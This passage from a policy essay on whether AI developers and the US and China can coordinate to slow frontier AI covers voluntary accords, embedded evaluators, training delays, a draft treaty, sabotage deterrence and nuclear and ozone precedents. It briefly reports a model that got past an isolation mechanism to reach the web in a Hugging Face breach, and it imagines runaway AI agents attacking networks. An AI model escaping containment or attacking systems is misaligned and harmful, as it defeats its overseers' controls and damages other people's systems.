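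Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. Musk also responded favourably. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord later that month, though this did not bind Google to Amodei's plan. Altman's and Musk's responses matter because the two are bitter rivals, and OpenAI competes directly with Amodei's company. But the part of the plan they could adopt immediately didn't require anyone to slow down.

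The same is true of the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Pichai, Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it on 29 September. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord calls for developers to monitor dangerous capabilities, block cyberattacks by their models, put a dedicated team in charge, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The companies already had several of these practices in place, but they had not always worked. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

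Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The most useful provision for later coordination may be the modest requirement that company representatives meet regularly to set standards. The companies could use those meetings to negotiate over the speed of AI development, although the Accord does not exempt them from competition law.

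### Can evaluators police the company they work in?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is sincere. But he also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf objects above all to letting the industry regulate itself.

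Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, and are backed by the threat of severe fines. He also asks who would pay evaluators who sit beside engineers earning several times as much. He argues that they would not be independent if the company's backers paid them well, and that they would eventually apply for jobs at the company if nobody did. He expects their relationship with the company to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its accounts.

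These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary evaluators for long. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's first report from inside the company, which supports part of the criticism. But METR could at least say that evidence was missing, which told outsiders more than they knew before. Amodei also wants much of what Karpf wants, and in November he proposed a law that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. They disagree more about who should write the rules than about whether there should be any. Karpf thinks the Federal Trade Commission could already do more to hold the industry liable for harm.

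### Fourteen days, or ninety

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the first steps in this series that restrict its own speed. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and this period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, because of safety and security concerns.

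A fixed wait before a company may use each new model has little effect while models take months to build, but a large effect if AI shortens the work. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and can't start until it is allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait then lengthens each round from 90 days to 104. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would more than double each round, to 24 days. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, however fast the research became. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four.

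In practice, engineers would keep working with the older model during the wait, so they would lose less time than this. A company might also update one model continuously and claim it never had a new one, so the rule needs someone inside the company who can tell what counts as a new model.

Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from everyone. Anthropic is willing to do alone roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. This difference suggests that a common rule could achieve considerably more than separate good intentions. A company that wants restraint but fears falling behind would likely act this way, though so would a company that wants credit for a small sacrifice.

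In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to capability. These would restrict the industry more than Anthropic's 14 days, but only once other developers accepted them.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect information on the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their techniques and restricting access to the findings. They are also adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

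Each company gave up the prestige of publishing a remarkable discovery and trusted the other to keep quiet too. Fierce competitors can evidently agree on what is too dangerous to release and say so together.

But keeping a secret is much easier than slowing down. A company that published the attack would endanger its own systems and customers and gain no lead in AI, so it has little reason to cheat. Security researchers have also long given people time to fix a flaw before announcing it. And if either company published the attack, everyone would know, whereas a secret training run could go unnoticed for months. Both companies kept the models that made the discoveries, and the statement did not announce a pause even in cryptography research, although *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one.

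### A safety pact or a cartel

Critics on the left and the right suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

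The suspicion is reasonable. If all the leading companies delayed their next models, they could save the cost of training them and keep selling their current ones. They could also support safety rules that large companies can easily afford but new ones can't. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition.

Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as attempts to entrench his company. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm just because it had followed the rules, as Mowshowitz reports approvingly. A company that only wanted to entrench itself would probably ask for protection from both state laws and liability. Lawmakers could also exempt small developers, but only until they came close to the frontier, because a newcomer that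 reached it without any limits would be the defector that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The cartel charge also weakens the claim that the companies could never coordinate. If a joint slowdown would make them richer, they have a selfish reason to agree to one. Competition law exists because rival companies can restrain themselves together when it is profitable. Cartels often collapse when a member cheats or a newcomer undercuts them, and a safety pact would face the same threats. A government supervising the pact could help with both, and also stop members from using it to raise prices.

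### Has anything slowed down?

The measurements available so far show no slowdown. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, where lower is better. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowing decline.

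If OpenAI had halved its new pace, its loss would still have been falling three and a half times as fast as before 2026, so a slowdown would have to cut the pace by much more than half to return to the earlier rate. These data do not show that the September promises failed, because most of the period came before the promises, the data are from one company, and loss does not capture what models learn in the later stages of training.

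Later evidence is no more encouraging. Kaplan's scores for successive versions of Claude Sonnet kept rising, though they don't measure the speed of progress, since the time between versions may vary. The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so both companies were still producing new systems while their leaders called for restraint.

It is too early to judge Anthropic's postponement. Starting a training run in January instead of November affects models released months later, and a six-week delay could easily be indistinguishable from normal variation in a company's schedule. A better test would be to compare the share of computing power that each company devotes to capabilities research before and after a promise, because an auditor could detect a change within weeks.

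### An offer that rivals could refuse

The executives have shown that they can sign a common document, open their companies to some outside scrutiny and delay a training run without ruin. So rivals can agree on at least some safety matters. But none of them has yet slowed down because another promised to slow down too, which is what coordination means here. The one company that restricted its own speed did not ask the others to match it.

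A direct test would need a more precise offer than any of these. Anthropic might, for example, offer to spend at most 15% of its computing power on capabilities research for six months from 1 March, provided that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI did the same. The offer could name the auditors, require two weeks' notice before any company withdrew and depend on the Justice Department's assurance that it would not sue. If a company refused publicly, everyone would know which one it was and what reasons it gave. The pessimists would then have evidence about the companies' intentions as well as their fears.

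If the others accepted, the agreement could work for as long as the next developers stayed far enough behind. The companies could extend that time by making their models harder to copy, but they could not stop a newcomer or foreign rival that refused to join.

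## Can states agree, and enforce it on others?

Companies cannot force a foreign rival to hold back, but governments can try, using export controls, sanctions, inspectors and armies. The fourth premise of the impossibility claim is that nobody can compel a party that refuses to stop, and the fifth is that one such party is enough to cause the disaster. Whether these premises hold depends on who refuses. A government can shut down a company on its own territory, and other states can withhold chips from a small country that can't make its own. China and the United States are much harder to compel, so the usual objection to an agreement between states is that China will never sign, or will sign and then cheat.

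### What the two governments have said

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety fairly often, but always in general terms. In Washington in September, Xi Jinping said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). He repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November and asked for more coordination against AI's security risks, according to the official Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

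A promise of human control rules out knowingly building a superintelligence that no one can control, but a leader who trusts his engineers can make the same promise and build as fast as possible. None of these statements includes an offer to slow down or a specific limit. They also require little sacrifice from China, because the country that is behind usually gains when the country ahead becomes more careful.

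President Trump has been more openly hostile to restraint. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). He agreed to an alert system for AI accidents that month, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

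Chinese officials and state-backed media had meanwhile called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. So each government suspected that talk of slowing down was a trick to benefit the other. They can't both be right about who would gain, and if both countries kept to a limit, it would probably disappoint anyone on either side who hoped to gain from it.

No American president has offered China a mutual halt, so there is little evidence either for the claim that "China will never agree" or for the idea that it would. At present the more visible obstacle is the Trump administration. That obstacle may be temporary, since Trump's term ends in January 2029, but people who expect superintelligence before then can't wait for his successor.

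### The September agreement

The United States and China have been trying to hold regular talks about AI for three years. Fudan University traces the effort to a meeting between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in May 2024. The talks then lapsed. Xiao, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue, given how fast AI was developing. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

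At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their announcements match almost word for word.

| Subject | The White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
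| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The term is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but negotiators who want to prohibit superintelligence could later have to explain to American officials that they don't mean all AI.

Neither the U.S. nor China promised to limit anything. Nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also haven't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

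Even so, if hundreds of runaway AI agents attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call over the channel could prevent retaliation. But a government can report accidents without giving up any of its lead, so the channel is little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit.

### Whether the November exchange took place

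On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked "at a technical level" and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more optimistic that day. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

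Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs. The meeting and the technical conversations are together enough to count as an "exchange", the word in both announcements. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, or any result from comparing their tests.

The meeting produced one new understanding, at least according to the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The official Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to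 keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also doesn't address the main danger, because a company could lose control of a superintelligence that no army had used.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts thought modest steps could lead to closer cooperation. The governments took 34 months to go from first agreeing to hold talks to agreeing on an incident channel. At that speed, modest steps would lead to a binding limit long after it was needed. But they took only four months to go from agreeing to resume the dialogue to setting up the channel, once both leaders wanted it.

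### A ban written out as a treaty

An agreement to limit AI would need to be much more detailed than anything Trump and Xi have discussed. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft of one in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

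1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or spend more than 10^23 on further training of an existing one. Developers must declare training above 10^22 operations and let inspectors monitor it.

2. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide must keep the chips at a registered site, where inspectors can check what they are doing.

3. Governments must prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or that would make the agreement impossible to check.

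4. If a country appears to be building superintelligence, members may respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. This applies to countries outside the agreement as well.

5. A member may leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it must help inspectors confirm that it won't be able to build a dangerous system once it has left.

The training limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the 10^26 associated with a frontier model, so it would end the development of new frontier models, though people could keep using today's AI. The limit on chips is low because adding a relatively small number of them greatly shortens training. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but 160 would need only six months.

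Cheaper training would weaken this limit, as it does others. The ban on research is meant to slow the fall in training costs, so it can't simply be dropped to make the treaty less intrusive.

The exit clause is the strangest part, because it lets a country leave the agreement but still forbids it to build superintelligence, which would presumably be its reason for leaving. Scher and his colleagues have a good reason for this, since a country that left legally and then built superintelligence would be as dangerous as one that cheated. But governments usually insist on being able to leave a treaty fully, and the American and Chinese armed forces would both object to this clause. If either country left anyway, only the other could do much about it.

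Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* has the same aim but puts more emphasis on making the threat of force believable, so he wants the great powers to state openly how much they fear superintelligence. A government that thinks its rivals are bluffing may test them, so vague threats can be more dangerous than clear ones. But the threat is believable only if the leaders making it really are that frightened, and nothing Trump or Xi has said suggests they are. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

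### Starting with rules at home

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, proposes a different order in *AI 2040: Plan A*, starting with domestic rules and seeking the wider agreement from there.

A government doesn't need anyone's permission to regulate its own companies, and it can learn to inspect data centres at home before it has to inspect a hostile country's. Domestic rules would also be a more convincing sign of American intentions than speeches. If American inspectors were already counting chips in Texas, Chinese officials would have better reason to believe an offer to count them in both countries.

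But the first country to regulate itself will be the only one holding back for a while. If its rules only require developers to report their work and admit inspectors, it gives up little. If the rules slow development, the objection that China would catch up applies in full until China joins. Congress could limit the loss by passing a law that requires reporting immediately but imposes speed limits only once China adopts its own. Such a law would also oblige China's leaders to respond.

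Plan A's open publication of new algorithms would reassure each side that the other had no secret breakthrough, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a way to restrain a rival state without its agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because each state knows this, none would try.

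A state would respond in stages, starting by spying on its rival's projects. If one looked threatening, the state could covertly spoil the training runs, for instance by corrupting data or damaging equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do these things, so a government that secretly hoped to win the race should expect interference. They want governments to make the stages clear in advance and to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

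A big advantage of deterrence over a treaty is that it can work on leaders who don't believe in the danger. In the two-state game, a state that put the chance of extinction at 1% expected to gain 13.85 points by racing while its rival held, and no threat to race in return could stop it. But suppose successful sabotage would destroy the project and leave the state 10 points worse off. The state would then do better to hold if it thought the chance of this happening was above 58%.

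That 58% has to include the chance that the rival would attack at all. If the state thought there was a 70% chance that the rival would attack and an 80% chance that the attack would work, the combined chance would be 56%, just below the threshold. Deterrence also has to work every time. If sabotage had an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, a state that tried three times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

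The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing, because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise, while progress towards superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. A government therefore risks either starting a war over an ordinary commercial system or waiting for certainty until it is too late to act. Sabotage often only delays a project, since engineers can repair the damage and restore the model from copies stored elsewhere. States that expect sabotage will also hide their data centres or put them underground, which makes spying and inspection harder.

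Treaties and deterrence can complement each other. A treaty sets a line, such as a number of operations or an unregistered site, so that both sides know what would provoke an attack. The threat of sabotage gives a member tempted to cheat a reason to keep its promise. Without an agreed line, I think it would be dangerous for two nervous governments with poor information to rely on deterrence for the next ten years, though they may end up doing so if talks fail.

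### Binding everyone else through chips

If the United States and China agreed, they would have considerable power over other countries. Advanced chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets new chips.

They could require the chip companies to sell large quantities only to sites that accept inspectors. A country that joined the agreement would get chips for hospitals, offices and customer service. One that refused would get no new chips, and those it already owned would wear out. Most countries have no prospect of building superintelligence, so they would give up little by joining and lose a lot by staying out.

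The premise that one defector is enough therefore needs to specify the defector.

| Who refuses | What it would need | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Tens of thousands of chips and permission to operate | Its own government |
| A country without advanced chip factories | Imported or smuggled chips | The countries in the supply chain, if they act together |
| A criminal group or small laboratory | A stolen or published model and cheap training methods | The police where it operates, if they know about it |
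| China or the United States | Mostly what it has already | The other, at the risk of war |

For the next few years, the last row is the serious problem. The rows above it become more serious with time, for three reasons.

The first is more efficient training, which steadily reduces the number of chips a hidden project needs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no government can take it back. A group that has one can skip the stage of training that uses the most computing power and use what computing power it has to make the model more dangerous. This is presumably why Scher and his colleagues set a lower cap on further training of existing models than on training new ones.

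The third reason is China's own chip industry. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, and that China had ordered few because it is trying to build its own chips. He thought China's industry was probably "many years behind". If he is right, the supply chain will remain a source of power over China for some time. But each year of restrictions gives Chinese firms a guaranteed market at home. If China could make enough good chips for itself, it could also sell them to countries the Americans had cut off.

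So if the two powers reached an agreement, they could enforce it on almost everyone else by controlling chips. Chip controls can't replace the agreement, though. They would be the strongest tool of a coalition that left China out, but China is the country most able to escape them.

### If an authoritarian state cheated

Amodei and many American officials fear that the United States would keep an agreement while China broke it in secret and won. The worry is reasonable because inspectors might find an American violation much sooner than a Chinese one. American companies have shareholders, talkative employees and a free press covering them, whereas the Chinese government can silence people who know about a violation.

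The damage a cheating state could do depends on what it hides. Suppose China needs one more year with all its chips to build superintelligence, and secretly keeps 5% of them. With today's methods, the hidden project would take 20 years. If its methods became twice as efficient each year, it would take about four years, and if they became six times as efficient each year, about two. A short agreement could therefore survive some cheating, but under a long one, the members would have to find the hidden chips or stop the methods from improving.

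The fear that China would cheat and *win* also makes most sense to people who think superintelligence would probably obey its builders. They may be right, but then part of the disagreement is about the technology.

Without an agreement, China can use all of its chips openly. An American who fears a Chinese victory should compare the chance that China wins by cheating on an agreement with the chance that it wins a race. If the United States has a large and lasting lead, racing may look better. Amodei's warning that Chinese companies may eventually pull ahead is a reason to doubt that the lead is that secure.

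Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust the United States. It has more advanced chips and the leading companies, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreements, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Xi would sign an agreement only if it reassured China as well as the United States.

### If enforcement led to war

Sanctions may not stop a determined government, and the next steps in both the MIRI draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* are acts of war. Such acts would be ugly against a small country, but against a nuclear power they could kill hundreds of millions of people to prevent something that might not have happened.

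The risk also accumulates. If enforcing a ban created a 1% chance each year of a war between great powers, the chance over twenty years would be 18%. Someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is more than 90% likely would readily accept that risk, since even a terrible war would leave survivors. For someone who puts extinction at 5%, the risk of war could easily outweigh the benefit of the ban.

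However, an open race also risks a preemptive attack. Rules can reduce this risk by giving a frightened government a step to take before attacking, such as demanding an inspection within days. Advocates of a ban would have a stronger case if they could show that their agreement makes war less likely overall. Nobody has a good way to estimate this, and people who dismiss the risk of war because extinction would be worse are taking for granted how likely extinction is.

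Much depends on how the United States and China respond the first time a country refuses inspectors. A middle-sized country would probably give in if the two acted together. If they backed different sides, the agreement might collapse over a data centre that neither had cared about before.

### A power to stop AI everywhere

An organisation that can find and stop any large AI project has to know where the chips are and have the power to enter private buildings and forbid certain research. A government could use such powers against political opponents or foreign competitors. The powers would also be hard to end, because officials could always say the danger had not passed.

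Limits on chips are the least worrying part. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the rule wouldn't affect a student's laptop or most small businesses. The ban on research is more worrying, because inspectors would have to judge what mathematicians and programmers are working on.

A body that can only prohibit AI projects is safer than one that also runs the world's only permitted project, which would have more power because it would control the technology everyone else had given up. The agreement could require American and Chinese officials to approve major decisions jointly, so that their rivalry protected other people from both. It would also help if the body's powers expired on a fixed date unless members renewed them. These measures would do little to reassure Chinese dissidents, because their government would have another legitimate reason to monitor computers.

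A superintelligence that obeyed its builders would give them far more power than any inspectorate would have, so refusing to create an enforcement body would not obviously protect freedom.

### Chip controls and trust

Export controls help states enforce an agreement but make it harder to reach one. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. According to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about that agreement that day and objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip restrictions among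 the threats to a fragile détente.

Bessent sees no conflict, because he thinks both sides can agree on keeping humans in charge of military operations while competing over everything else. This works for an incident channel, but it would work much less well for a limit on development. Chinese officials would ask whether the United States, which is trying to keep China permanently behind, was proposing the limit to formalize its lead.

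The United States could instead use the controls to bargain. It could let China buy better chips for ordinary uses if they go to registered sites with inspectors, and China could open its chip factories in return. China would get computing power that it can't yet make for itself, and the United States would learn where that computing power was.

China could take the chips and then expel the inspectors. Delivering the chips in small batches, with each batch depending on the last inspection, would limit the loss. American officials would also have to stop treating their chip lead as non-negotiable, and Chinese officials would have to let foreigners into factories they regard as vital to national security. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two sides build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen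 even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their tariff deal still unfinished.

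## What past restraint of dangerous technologies shows

Rivals negotiated over frightening technologies before Trump and Xi did. People who think an agreement on superintelligence is hopeless tend to cite nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions, while optimists prefer the ozone layer and human cloning. Because either side can support its view by choosing its examples, it is fairer to compare every case on the same five points: whether the people who had to act believed in the danger, how much benefit they gave up, whether anyone could detect cheating, how many parties mattered, and whether restraint held.

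### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the offer was the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy.

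The plan began with a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a UN authority to own the raw materials for bombs and carry out all work with military uses. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have an advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

Baruch made the plan much harder for Moscow to accept, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet counterproposal was just as lopsided. It required the Americans to destroy their bombs within three months and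 left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Many Americans believed that atomic bombs would destroy whole cities in the next major war. Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb or an arms race. American officials also worried too little about an arms race, because they expected to win it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. In 1944 the government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

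The plan's failure therefore fits the idea that restraint depends on belief in the danger. But Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for so many reasons that removing one would not have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country. He might have refused them even if the bomb had terrified him. This supports the view that fear alone would not produce an agreement on superintelligence.

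Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a single worldwide monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than targeted controls. Nuclear history after the plan failed gives this some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a weaker body than the proposed monopoly, began work in 1957, and its inspectors later became essential to the treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

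### From five nuclear states to nine

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them. The other members promised not to build any and agreed to admit inspectors. In return, they got help with nuclear power and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament.

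Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). They are the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The researcher Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. If nine of those programmes led to today's arsenals, 71% to 76% did not. Some of the others never got beyond discussion, so the percentage makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was. Many of the countries that held back, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection and so had less need for a bomb of their own.

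Inspectors have made cheating harder but have not prevented it. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The five original nuclear states gave up much less. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. But 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed over regional disputes. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks such conferences should not focus on these disputes. By October, Iran was under American attack and considering leaving the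 treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a good result because the world can survive a ninth, but it might not survive a single superintelligence. If 31 countries each had an independent 71% chance of abandoning a superintelligence project, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.71^31, or about 1 in 40,000. Far fewer than 31 countries could build one today, but over several decades a ban would need a much better record than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

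### A secret germ weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germs when the country already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973, an organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist,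 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Even if the workforce averaged only 10,000, it put in about 160,000 person-years before a senior insider described the programme to the West. The 1% yearly chance that any one employee reports a secret AI project therefore looks far too high for a police state. Many of the Soviet staff did not know what their work was for, but a secret AI project could also divide up its work to keep staff from knowing its purpose.

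Some Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were also cheating, and without inspections they had little reason to change their minds. The treaty has still been useful, since few countries have tried to build such weapons. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an American think tank's review of past arms control attempts, counts it among the most successful agreements despite its violators. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and could hide them.

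### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after about nine months of formal negotiation and before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

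The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened the treaty several times until it required an almost complete phase-out. Every UN member has joined, about 99% of the controlled substances are out of use, and the ozone layer is recovering. An agreement can therefore start weak and become strict, which is what supporters of pacing AI development hope for.

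Cutting CFCs was cheap. A few chemical companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell substitutes. American officials calculated that doing so would benefit the United States more than it cost even if no other country joined in, so in the two-state game, restraint was its best choice whatever the other state did. Rich countries helped poor ones with the cost, and treaty members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out.

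Air sampling can also reveal violations of the CFC ban, whereas it can't detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

### Cloned and edited babies

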